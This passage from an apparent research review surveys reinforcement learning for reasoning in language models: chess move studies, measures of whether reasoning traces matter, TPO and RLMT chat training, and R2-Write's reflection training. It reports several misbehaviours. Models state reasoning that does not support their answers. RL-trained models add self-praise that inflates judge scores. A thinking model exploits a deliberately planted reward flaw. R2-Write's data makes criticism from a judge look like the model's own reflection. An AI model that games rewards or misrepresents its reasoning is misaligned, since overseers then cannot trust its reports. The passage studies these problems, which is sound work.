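where $R$ is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, $L$ the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $T$ the number of pretraining tokens. $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations spent on RL. At $C = 10^{20}$ the second term disappears, and lowering the loss from 0.52 to 0.50 raises the predicted score from about 19% to 24%.

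Weakly pretrained models did not catch up as RL compute increased. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and puzzle score strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99, and models with more pretraining improved faster. According to the fitted $g$, ten times as many pretraining tokens added nearly two points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. When the researchers left the model size being predicted out of the fit, the formula's typical error was below two points for the smaller models but about five points for the 680-million-parameter models.

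This relation fits both sides of the dispute, because a method would depend on its starting model whether it only selects existing abilities or builds new ones from them. As in Yue's experiments, pass@1 rose with RL while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for all but the smallest of the four model sizes.

### What happened to individual moves

Chess let Shen and colleagues examine how RL affected a model's move choices when pass@16 stayed flat. They sampled 128 traces for each puzzle position from a 50-million-parameter model and used them to estimate the probability of every legal move before and after RL.

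If RL only sharpened the model's preferences, the new probabilities would be roughly a power of the old ones:

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s)^{\alpha}$$

for a move $a$ in position $s$, with $\alpha$ above 1. Suppose three moves have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With $\alpha = 2$ these become 78%, 20% and 2%. The favourite gains, but the order cannot change. After 750 steps of RL, the best single value was 1.35, so the model had become sharper on average. By the researchers' measure, however, this uniform sharpening explained only 17% of the overall change in its move probabilities.

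The rest depended on puzzle difficulty. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder ones, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. But it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already ranked first, while the correct move stayed outside the top three, which helps explain why pass@16 barely changed.

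One of the hardest puzzles shows both effects. The pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. Supervised fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, but the right one was still unlikely. During RL, the right move became the most likely, though another wrong move kept a substantial share of the probability.

These discoveries are real changes of preference, but they do not show that RL created moves the starting model could not produce. A move with a 4% probability turns up at least once in 28% of groups of eight samples, which is often enough for GRPO to reinforce it. It would almost certainly turn up in 100 attempts, so Yue and colleagues would count it as something the starting model could already do. But if a puzzle needs three moves in a row, each with a 4% chance, the model would find the full solution only about once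 in 16,000 attempts. Making each move more likely could let the model find a solution it practically never found before, even though every move in it was already possible.

The test positions also did not appear in the training data. RL could not have reinforced the right move in those positions, so it must have changed something more general about how the model considers or chooses moves. After RL, the traces included better candidate moves, and the model more often chose the best one it had considered. The search grew wider but not deeper, and few traces followed the correct line to a depth of four even after 1,000 steps. These changes suggest that RL improved the model's choice of what to consider more than its ability to plan far ahead.

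To check whether the results extend beyond chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. They saved 14 versions during pretraining, starting at 10 billion tokens, and gave each the same supervised fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems. Lower pretraining loss again predicted higher scores after RL, and versions with more pretraining improved faster. Loss and token count changed together in this single run, so it can't separate their effects. The researchers also didn't repeat the analysis of individual steps, so the evidence for surfaced moves comes only from chess.

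### Good moves with the wrong explanation

Shen's models reasoned in moves alone. In a second chess study, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) used an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which explained its choices in English. They wanted to know how the supervised data used before RL would affect the reasoning after it.

They concentrated on two kinds of data. Best Move examples gave a position and the best move, with no explanation. Best Line examples gave a sequence of four to six moves, counting both players' moves, followed by how much the position would improve. For the larger training runs, they added a little of their other chess data to each kind. RL then rewarded good answers on four tasks, including playing a move and picking the best of five candidates.

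Both kinds of data led to similarly strong play, but the reasoning differed. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, checked whether each final answer agreed with the trace before it. After Best Line training, the traces mostly stayed consistent with the answers through RL. After Best Move training, RL improved the model's moves, but its answers increasingly did not follow from its reasoning. The researchers suggest that this model had learned to choose strong moves directly but not to explain them, and may have been justifying a move it had already chosen. This explanation fits the training, since Best Move rewards an immediate answer, while Best Line requires the model to follow the moves that come next.

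Best Line also made RL more stable and gave better results on chess tasks that RL had not covered. Neither dataset taught written deliberation. A third did, by describing a chess engine's search in sentences, but it worked badly on its own. After a short training run, a small model could predict 71% of the third dataset's tokens almost with certainty, compared with 24% for Best Line. Most of the text was stock phrasing, so it contained little chess to learn. Step-by-step traces, even correct ones, apparently train a model poorly if most of their words could appear in any other trace.

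*Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) also links the quality of traces to the results of RL. It suggests that traces for harder puzzles may not capture why the best move works, which would limit how much a reward on the answer can improve them. But Dionisopoulos and colleagues' Best Move model improved even as its traces became less consistent with its moves, so RL can apparently improve the answer without improving the traces.

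### When the trace makes no difference to the answer

A consistent trace might still be unnecessary, if the model would have given the same answer without it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, devised two measures to test for this. The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts the trace off after each token and records how likely the model then is to give its original answer:

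$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the answer after the first $k$ tokens of the trace, $p_T$ is its probability after all $T$ tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they separate. Suppose the probability stays at 10% for the first 80% of the trace and then jumps to 90%. The divergence between 10% and 90% is 0.53 with base-2 logarithms, so CIR is 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.42. If the probability is already 90% before the trace begins and stays there, CIR is zero. A high CIR shows only that the trace influenced the answer, so a trace that led the model from a correct answer to a wrong one would also score highly.

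The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether another reader could follow the trace. The researchers delete the final answer from the trace and give the rest to a verifier, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the verifier reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. A vague trace scores poorly because the verifier needs the question to work out the answer.

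Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 40 puzzle and calculation tasks, rewarding only the answer. Accuracy generally improved, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, meaning the trace hardly affected the answer. On a matrix task, the traces shrank to a general plan with no intermediate results. On a number puzzle called Futoshiki, Llama-3.2-3B's final trace was the words "reasoning process here", copied from its instructions.

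The researchers also trained the same model to answer directly, without a reasoning trace. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the direct-answer model did about as well as the one with a trace, finishing 5 points ahead on average. On the other tasks, the model with a trace finished 18 points ahead. This comparison is stronger evidence than either measure alone because it shows on which tasks reasoning improved the answers.

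Both measures fell on some tasks but rose reliably on those where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. CIR also rose on Countdown. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. The tasks likely differ because a small model can learn some of the puzzles through a shortcut, whereas hard mathematics problems require intermediate steps. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B, more tasks also ended with a high SR.

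Advice and essays would need different measures. CIR tracks the probability of one particular answer, but an essay's exact wording can depend on the trace even when its quality does not. SR would penalize a useful plan that leaves the writer several options. Training matched models with and without a trace, as Bhaskar and colleagues did for chat, is a more direct test for such tasks.

Two changes to the training made traces matter more. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, the researchers fine-tuned the model before RL on reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. Fine-tuning on 64 examples raised CIR after RL from 0.05 to about 0.4, and SR from less than 0.1 to 0.65. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without fine-tuning to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples. As with priming in Countdown, a few demonstrations supplied a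 way of reasoning that RL alone had not produced.

The other change, adding CIR or SR to the reward, raised both measures without any expert traces. The model's traces also contained more of the steps the task required. The gain in SR remained when the traces were stripped of restatements of the question, which a model could otherwise use to raise its score. The model relied on its trace more, but its accuracy stayed about the same as with a reward on the answer alone.

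## Training a model to think before it chats: reinforcement learning with a preference reward model

No program can rank every possible piece of advice the way a chess engine ranks moves, so the best evidence on open-ended tasks comes from comparing matched models with and without a reasoning trace. Two groups have trained such models using a reward model to score the answers. The first group trained on pairs of responses, and the second mainly used reinforcement learning.

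### Thought Preference Optimization

*Thinking LLMs* (Wu, Lan and colleagues, 2024) introduces Thought Preference Optimization (TPO), a method meant to teach a chat model to think without examples of thinking. The researchers instructed Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write its thoughts and then a response, and generated eight outputs for each of 5,000 instructions. A reward model, ArmoRM, scored the responses without seeing the thoughts. For each instruction, the best and worst outputs, including their thoughts, became a pair for DPO. The researchers repeated this for up to four rounds with new instructions, and trained a second copy of the model in the same way without thoughts.

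To stop responses from growing longer each round, they adjusted the scores for length:

$$s_i \leftarrow N(s_i) - \rho\,N(l_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is a response's score, $l_i$ is its length, and $N$ converts each into standard deviations from the average for that instruction. Suppose one response is 1.5 standard deviations above average in score and 2 above in length, while another is 1 above in score and 0.5 below in length. With $\rho = 0.5$, their adjusted scores are 0.5 and 1.25, so the shorter response ranks higher.

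Thinking made the model worse at first. Before training, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 16.4% when the prompt asked it to write a draft and evaluate it, compared with 24.9% when it answered directly. After one round of training, the thinking model still trailed the direct model, 31.0% to 37.6%. It led 52.5% to 45.2% after the third round, but only 50.8% to 48.4% after the fourth. The headline comparison, 52.5% to 48.4%, uses each model's best round. On Arena-Hard, the thinking model reached 37.3% and the direct model 33.0%.

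Under Hanna and Corrado's condition, training should tend to remove thoughts that make answers worse. TPO avoids this because its preference pairs compare one thought-and-response with another, never with a direct answer. The researchers also counted outputs that broke the format as losers. The model could still shorten its thoughts, and over four rounds they shrank by 30% with the draft-and-evaluate prompt and by 61% with a more general one.

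GPT-4 also preferred the thinking model's answers in non-reasoning categories such as marketing, health and translation. But one published example, about the smallest breed of dog, shows how a plausible-looking trace can harm an answer. The model drafts a short, sensible reply about the Chihuahua, then revises it to be more engaging. The final version gives an average height of 15–23 cm and adds that exceptional specimens reach "a mere 10 inches (25 cm)", which is taller than the average it has just given.

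### Reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking

Reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT), a method from Bhaskar and colleagues, is ordinary RLHF except that the model writes a reasoning trace before it answers. As in TPO, the reward model scores only the answer.

Training usually began with a warm start, in which the researchers fine-tuned the model on plans followed by responses that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for about 6,000 prompts. For reinforcement learning they used about 7,500 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and Skywork, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored them. This stage took only 120 steps and about 60,000 responses.

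The experiments covered the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each trained with GRPO, PPO and DPO, with and without reasoning traces. The chat average below is the mean of WildBench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2. WildBench counts for more than the others because its scale runs from −100 to 100 instead of 0 to 100.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no trace | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trace | Qwen2.5-7B base, no trace | Qwen2.5-7B base, trace |
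|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | – | −19.8 | −20.8 |
| SFT | 18.5 | 19.4 | 12.0 | 18.8 |
| SFT + DPO | 26.1 | 30.1 | 19.0 | 25.7 |
| SFT + PPO | 37.4 | 42.7 | 26.5 | 29.4 |
| SFT + GRPO | 35.8 | 44.0 | 31.0 | 34.7 |

### How much of the gain came from thinking

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 33.9 points, from 10.1 to 44.0, and about three quarters of that gain came from training without thinking traces. Supervised fine-tuning on answers alone accounts for 8.4 points, and GRPO without traces for another 17.3. The remaining 8.2 points are the difference between the final models with and without traces.

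For this model, almost all of the benefit from the traces appeared during reinforcement learning. Traces raised the score by only 0.9 points after supervised fine-tuning, but GRPO then added 24.6 points with traces and 17.3 without. The resulting 8.2-point lead slightly overstates the benefit, because the model without traces did better with PPO, reaching 37.4. Compared with that score, the lead is 6.6 points.

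The Qwen base model shows the opposite pattern. After supervised fine-tuning, the version that imitated Gemini's planning traces led the version without traces by 6.8 points. GRPO then added 19.0 points to the version without traces and 15.9 to the version with them, which narrowed the lead to 3.7 points.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the exception among the four models. For the Llama base model and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the versions with traces also scored at least 4 points higher than those without after supervised fine-tuning. But the warm start alone lowered the chat average of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 23.1 to 21.1 with traces and 17.1 without. GRPO then raised the version with traces to 39.2.

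A second group, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), reused the same two datasets in *RRC* to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several other reward models. After supervised fine-tuning, the model with traces scored 27.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and the one without scored 23.7%. Reinforcement learning with a conventional 8-billion-parameter reward model raised these scores to 33.2% and 30.1%, without widening the gap. In every pair they trained, the model with traces scored higher on both AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench, so it is fairly certain that the traces help. Whether the benefit comes from the warm start or from reinforcement learning seems to vary with the setup, even for the same starting model.

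### Without a warm start

Bhaskar and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to the base models, giving them only a template with tags, much as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. With reasoning traces and GRPO, Llama's chat average rose from −28.7 to 15.6 and Qwen's from −20.8 to 29.0. Both scored higher than the instruct versions released by Meta and Qwen, which had gone through far larger post-training pipelines.

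In the matched PPO runs, Llama scored about the same before training with the thinking template (−28.7) as without it (−28.4). After training, it scored 13.4 with thinking traces and 7.3 without. Llama had no examples of planning to copy, so this lead must have developed during reinforcement learning. However, the model with traces did worse on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, scoring 31.5 compared with 44.4 for the model without. PPO barely worked on Qwen, which finished at −19.4 with traces and −22.0 without.

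Fresh samples may be especially important without a warm start. When Bhaskar and colleagues applied TPO to the Llama base model, its chat average was −4.6, compared with 15.6 for RLMT. With a warm start, scores rose as the samples became fresher, from 21.7 for a single round of DPO on the starting model's responses to 27.0 for TPO's repeated rounds and 35.4 for GRPO, which samples throughout training. PPO also samples throughout training but reached only 25.2, so the choice of algorithm matters too.

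### The reward model and the prompts mattered more

For the Llama base model with traces, replacing ArmoRM with Skywork-V2, a newer version of the default reward model, raised the final chat average from 14.8 to 39.0. Without traces, the same change raised it from 8.8 to 33.1. Traces added about 6 points with either reward model, while changing the reward model added about 24.

TPO got its best results with ArmoRM. In Bhaskar's run with traces, ArmoRM raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 29.7 to 43.3 but lowered the WildBench score from −1.6 to −5.9 and a creative-writing score from 75.1 to 63.3. Wu, Lan and colleagues relied mainly on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, so they could have missed a similar drop.

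Wang and colleagues changed how the reward model's judgments become rewards. They used a generative reward model, a language model that reads two responses and writes which is better. The usual approach takes the probability of its verdict as the reward, which works poorly because a model that has just reasoned its way to a verdict tends to be almost certain of it. Wang and colleagues instead compared each response with several fixed reference answers and counted the wins:

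$$r(x,o_i) = \alpha\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[o_i \succ a_k]$$

A response $o_i$ that beats six of eight reference answers $a_k$ gets a reward of $6\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. With a majority vote over eight judgments per comparison, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose to 41.3% with reasoning traces and 34.8% without. This 6.5-point gap was the largest in the experiments, so a more precise reward may help a thinking model more than one that doesn't think. That is only a possibility, because the gap was 2.6 points when the same method used a smaller reward model.

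The training prompts also had a larger effect than the traces. The Llama base model with traces had a chat average of 35.4 with the WildChat prompts, 32.2 with prompts from UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, and 25.5 with a random selection of Tülu 3 prompts. This 9.9-point range is wider than any gap between matched models in the table. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the lowest score to the many mathematics and safety-testing prompts in the Tülu 3 selection, and suspect that UltraFeedback's prompts were too simple.

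By contrast, the results did not depend much on the teacher. When GPT-4.1-mini, which is not a reasoning model, wrote the warm-start examples instead of Gemini, the Llama base model trained with GRPO still scored 36.7 with traces and 33.2 without.

### Reasoning learned from mathematics

Bhaskar and colleagues also tested several released models that had learned to reason mainly from mathematics. The first and third rows below show ordinary chat models for comparison.

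| Model | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −7.0 | 32.1 | 55.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct + RLMT | 50.4 | 58.7 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.2 | 37.1 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct + RLMT | 46.3 | 50.5 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −10.2 | 23.8 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −29.8 | 16.2 | 40.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 | 35.4 | 53.2 |
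| OpenThinker2-7B | 15.8 | 47.7 | 68.4 |
| OpenThinker2-7B + RLMT | 21.7 | 52.7 | 68.8 |

The two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 write long traces, yet they score below the ordinary chat models from the same families on WildBench and AlpacaEval 2. OpenThinker2, which also learned from R1's traces, does better. All of them score well below the RLMT models on WildBench. These models differ in their starting points and training data, so the table doesn't establish that the subject of the traces caused the differences in score.

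An experiment in the paper's appendix does isolate the effect of the subject used for reinforcement learning. The researchers gave the warm-started Llama base model 120 steps of reinforcement learning on chat, mathematics, or an equal mixture of the two. They chose mathematics problems that the warm-started models solved some of the time, so that GRPO would have both successes and failures to compare. The table gives the results for the models with traces.

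| Reinforcement learning on | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (warm start only) | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Mathematics | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |
| Mathematics and chat | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |
| Chat | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |

Training on mathematics improved performance in mathematics but did not change performance in chat, which agrees with Huan's and Ren's finding that rewarding correct mathematics does little for open-ended answers. Training on a mixture of the two kept most of the gain in mathematics but lost much of the gain on AlpacaEval 2, probably in part because the model received only half as much chat training.

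A model that already reasons well may gain less from later chat training. RLMT raised OpenThinker2's chat average by only about 4 points, to 31.0, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 39.2. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in a controlled setting in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and then chat, its final chat average was 9.6 points lower than after chat training alone.

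Their proposed explanation is entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy usually fell during mathematics training and rose during chat training. A model with low entropy writes similar answers each time it samples, so reinforcement learning has fewer alternatives to choose between. However, training on chat first does not always solve the problem. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on chat and then mathematics, its chat average finished at −0.1, compared with 31.0 for the opposite order.

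### How the planning changed

Bhaskar and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to compare the traces that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote for WildBench's prompts before and after reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1-mini listed the features of each trace, picked out consistent differences, and then judged which version showed each feature more strongly across all 1,024 prompts.

Before reinforcement learning, the model tended to lay out sections and subsections in order and work through a checklist. Afterwards, it more often began with the user's constraints and the relevant subtopics, then grouped related ideas before planning the details. It also went back to earlier parts of the plan to refine them or connect them with later points. In one example, when asked for a thread of tweets, the model collects the requirements, plans how the thread should progress, checks the plan against a list and notes some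 changes before writing.

At least some of these traces meet the strict definition of extended open-ended reasoning, because returning to a plan and changing it is revision. GPT-4.1-mini both proposed the differences and scored them, so the evidence is weaker than counts of a feature chosen in advance. It also doesn't show which habits improved the answers. Most of the change is in planning, which fits the finding in *R2-Write* (2026) that reasoning models mainly plan when they write and seldom verify or backtrack.

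In RLMT's Llama run without a warm start, traces and answers both grew longer during training, whereas TPO's thoughts shrank. The different starting models may explain this. TPO began with a chat model that wrote long thoughts when prompted, including a complete draft of the response with one of its prompts, and much of that text may have been unnecessary. The Llama run began with a base model that did not already write such thoughts, and more planning may have earned it higher rewards. Even after a warm start, RLMT's traces were far shorter than those that reasoning models write for mathematics.

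### Length, flattery and human readers

Length is unlikely to explain the gap between matched models, although a judge that favours long answers could produce these results without any improvement in quality. GRPO lengthened the Llama base model's answers by 170 words with traces and 166 words without. AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for length, and Arena-Hard for style. Models without traces made more use of formatting, adding an average of 6.8 bullet points per answer, compared with 3.1 for models with traces.

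The thinking model also learned other tricks. Bhaskar and colleagues counted closing lines that invite another message, such as an offer to explain something further, and phrases praising the model's own answer as comprehensive or thorough. The share of answers with such a closing line rose by 23 percentage points with traces and 18 without. Self-praise rose by 22 points with traces and 11 without. The benchmark judges are language models too, so self-praise might raise the scores they give, as it apparently raised the reward model's scores.

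Another test deliberately flawed the reward by adding half a standard deviation to the score of any response containing the word "absolutely". The thinking model exploited the flaw sooner. After 70 steps, the word appeared in 96% of its responses and 19% of the non-thinking model's, and by step 100 both were at about 95%. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's training because of reward hacking. RLMT's 120 steps are too few to show whether a thinking model would resist reward hacking under longer training.

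In a blind comparison, people ranked answers to 50 WildBench prompts from the Llama base model after GRPO with traces, the same model after GRPO without traces, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They preferred the model with traces to the one without 62% of the time, and to the larger model 60% of the time. With 50 prompts, a 62% win rate is compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 74%, so the result supports the automatic scores but would not be convincing alone.

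The same comparison is a reason to distrust some of the gains from reinforcement learning. On WildBench, the judge model scored the small model without traces at 33.2 and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct at 16.3. The human readers preferred the larger model in 60% of cases, even though its answers were often very short. The sample is again small, but reinforcement learning may have raised the small models' scores more than it improved their answers. This is less of a problem for the comparison between matched models, since both were trained with the same reward model.

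### Limited gains outside chat

Thinking helps less reliably with stories than with general chat. In the creative writing benchmark, models write 96 story chapters that must satisfy various constraints, and GPT-4.1 scores them from 0 to 100. After PPO, all four models scored higher with thinking traces than without. After GRPO, however, the Llama base model scored 80.9 with traces and 84.2 without. With Skywork-V2 as the reward model, it again scored slightly lower with traces, and with ArmoRM it scored 7.9 points lower.

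The thinking models had no consistent advantage in mathematics either. After GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2% of MATH-500 problems with traces and 50.6% without. The researchers attribute this to the reward model, which was trained mostly on general chat. TPO did worse, and its accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell during training. Only 2.2% of its training instructions concerned mathematics.

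Both RLMT and its counterpart without traces also made models worse at following exact instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's IFEval score fell from 75.6 to 57.1 after training with traces and to 61.2 after training without them. A reward model trained on general preferences may not penalize a response for using commas when told not to, so reinforcement learning would do little to preserve that ability. A checklist reward could address such requirements directly, but a released Qwen model trained with one scored well below the RLMT model on chat and creative writing.

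The researchers trained only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters because they lacked the computing power for larger ones. In Ren's experiment, mathematics traces harmed chat answers less in larger models, which suggests that model size could also affect the value of chat traces.

### Old habits or new ones

Bhaskar and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from strengthening the model's existing habits and how much from learning new ones, either in the warm start or during reinforcement learning. Some of their results support the first explanation. With only about 2,000 of the WildChat prompts, GRPO raised the Llama base model's chat average from 11.5 to 32.1, and using all of them raised it to 35.4. Such a large gain from so few prompts is easier to explain if the model could already produce good answers and needed to produce them more often.

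The runs without a warm start show that a model can develop useful planning without copying another model's traces, but the planning may not be new, since pretraining text contains outlines, drafts and discussions of how to write. The warm-started models are even harder to interpret, because their more iterative planning could be a new strategy, or a habit from pretraining or Gemini's examples that was rare until the reward made it common.

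A chat version of pass@k would help separate these explanations. Researchers could sample a hundred answers from the warm-started model, have people choose the best, and compare it with a typical answer from the model after reinforcement learning. If the two were equally good, reinforcement learning would mostly have made good answers more frequent. If the trained model's answer were clearly better, that would be evidence that it produces answers of a quality the earlier model rarely or never reached. Using the training reward model to choose the best answer would not be a fair test, because the trained model has had 120 steps to learn that reward model's weaknesses.

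## R²-Write: teaching reflection and revision for writing tasks

In Bhaskar and colleagues' chat experiments, reinforcement learning mostly changed how models planned. In *R2-Write* (April 2026), researchers at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab instead tried to teach models to reflect (find faults in a draft) and revise (fix them) during writing tasks. They first measured how much thinking helps existing reasoning models write.

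### A large gain in mathematics, a small one in writing

The researchers tested three pairs of models. HelloBench is another set of long writing tasks, and both writing scores are out of 100.

| Without thinking / with thinking | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | WritingBench | HelloBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.6 / 73.9 | 88.2 / 97.5 | 78.2 / 79.1 | 79.8 / 80.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.9 / 67.3 | 86.8 / 96.4 | 71.2 / 71.8 | 71.9 / 72.2 |
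| DeepSeek-V3.1 / DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 43.9 / 87.5 | 92.2 / 98.8 | 78.8 / 79.0 | 77.4 / 78.0 |

A ceiling on the writing scores doesn't explain the small gains. MATH-500 left little room for improvement, yet thinking still removed about four fifths of Qwen3-30B-A3B's errors there. On WritingBench, the smaller Qwen3-8B reached 83.8 after the Tongyi researchers trained it, so 79.1 was not close to the limit.

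The grading could still hide a real improvement, because a judge model may give similar marks to most competent texts, whereas an AIME answer is either right or wrong. In the original WritingBench results, for example, the small model that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on writing examples scored almost as high as DeepSeek-R1.

It also matters whether each pair is one model with two modes or two separate models. The paper labels the Qwen3-30B-A3B pair as two separately trained models, Instruct and Thinking. Willison (2025) notes in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507* that Qwen released a hybrid with both modes in April 2025 and switched to separate models in July. But the mathematics scores in the pilot study are much closer to those Qwen reports for the hybrid. The thinking scores below come from Qwen's model card for *Qwen3 30B A3B Thinking 2507*.

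| Qwen3-30B-A3B | AIME 2025 | WritingBench | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April hybrid, thinking off | 21.6 | 72.2 | 68.1 |
| April hybrid, thinking on | 70.9 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| July model without thinking | 61.3 | 85.5 | 86.0 |
| July model with thinking | 85.0 | 85.0 | 84.4 |

The researchers may therefore have tested the hybrid, which would make the comparison fairer, since separately trained models differ in more than whether they think. Their Qwen3-8B pair, which is one model with two system prompts, shows the same pattern.

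Qwen's figures also suggest that the benefit of thinking depends on how well a model writes without it. Thinking raised the hybrid's WritingBench score by 4.8 points, five times the gain in the pilot study. Better post-training for direct answers raised scores more than thinking did. The July model without thinking scored 13.3 points higher than the hybrid with thinking off, and slightly higher than its thinking counterpart.

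### Plans without checks

To find out why thinking helped so little, the Tongyi researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in three models' traces, using Gandhi and colleagues' four behaviours plus summarizing. On MATH-500, verification and backtracking often helped the models reach the right answer. On WritingBench, verification and backtracking were rare, and the traces consisted mainly of subgoals, such as deciding what each section should contain.

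A response from a different writing model, printed in *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025), contains an inconsistency that a check could catch. The prompt asked for a 400-word ghost story with "clear logic". In the trace, the plan is that the narrator's mother died giving birth to the narrator, but in the story the narrator remembers her humming lullabies in a rocking chair. The trace lists checking for logical inconsistencies as a final step, but it ends before the model has written a draft, so there was nothing to check.

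Claude's labels may understate how often models check their writing, because its instructions illustrated verification with mathematical examples, such as confirming that 5 + 3 = 8. Even if checks are rare, that doesn't show that more of them would improve the writing, so the researchers had to train a model to find out.

### Turning criticism into self-criticism

Writing is partly a matter of taste, but a judge can identify some faults, such as a missed requirement, a repeated paragraph or a wrong citation. The researchers expected reflection to help with these faults, just as checking helps in mathematics.

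The researchers took 20,000 writing requests from a dataset built in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (Wang, Que and colleagues, 2025) and added 10,000 requests for research reports, with source material attached. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a checklist for each request. The researchers kept the requests on which Qwen3-30B-A3B's answer fell furthest below a reference answer, using 3,000 for supervised fine-tuning and 5,000 for reinforcement learning.

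The supervised examples came from a loop between two models:

1. A writer model produces a trace and a first draft.
2. A judge model scores the draft against the checklist and describes its faults.
3. The writer model restates the criticism as its own thoughts and proposes specific changes. Its instructions encourage phrases such as "Wait, I notice that" and forbid any mention of outside feedback.
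4. The writer model revises the draft, and the judge scores it again.
5. The revision stays in the example only if the score has risen. The loop stops when the draft reaches a target score or after at most three rounds.

The finished trace contains the original plan, the complete first draft and the reflections. The last revised version becomes the answer. Unlike the ghost story's trace, this one includes a draft that the model can examine.

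However, the self-criticism is staged, because the judge found the faults using a checklist that the trained model won't have. The model could learn the phrasing and announce faults that aren't there, much as Ren and colleagues' small models kept writing "wait" without correcting anything. The researchers designed a process reward to discourage this.

### Paying only for sound reflections

For reinforcement learning, the researchers used PPO, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge. It compares the model's answer with a strong reference answer and gives an answer reward $R_a$ of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. It then picks out the reflections in the trace. A reflection scores +1 if the fault is real and worth fixing, the proposed change fits the checklist, and the final answer makes that change. If any of these fails, the reflection scores −1. The process reward $R_p$ is the average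 over all $K$ reflections, and the total is

$$R_p=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}R_p^{(i)}, \qquad R=\begin{cases}\alpha R_a+(1-\alpha)R_p & \text{if } R_a>0\\ 0 & \text{if } R_a=0\end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 0.25$. A losing answer earns nothing for its reflections, so the model cannot profit from good-looking self-criticism alone.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to plan a shopping centre's anniversary week on a budget of 500,000 yuan. One reflection identifies a clash between a light show running from noon to 8 p.m. and a celebrity appearance in the same plaza, and the revision moves the show to 6 p.m. This useful reflection scores +1. If the trace also included a false complaint that the plan has no budget table, that reflection would score −1, so $R_p$ would be 0. If the answer beats the reference, the total would then be 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25, compared with 1 without the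 false complaint.

If the trace contained only the spurious complaint, the total would be 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. A losing answer gets 0, so the formula as printed can favour a worse answer over a better one. The researchers may have intended the opposite weights, since they describe $\alpha$ as controlling the weight of process supervision. With the weights swapped, the three totals would be 0.75, 1 and 0.5, all above 0.

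The formula is also undefined for a trace without reflections, because $K$ would be zero. If the training code sets $R_p$ to 0 in that case, reflecting raises $R_p$ on average only when more than half of the model's reflections are sound.

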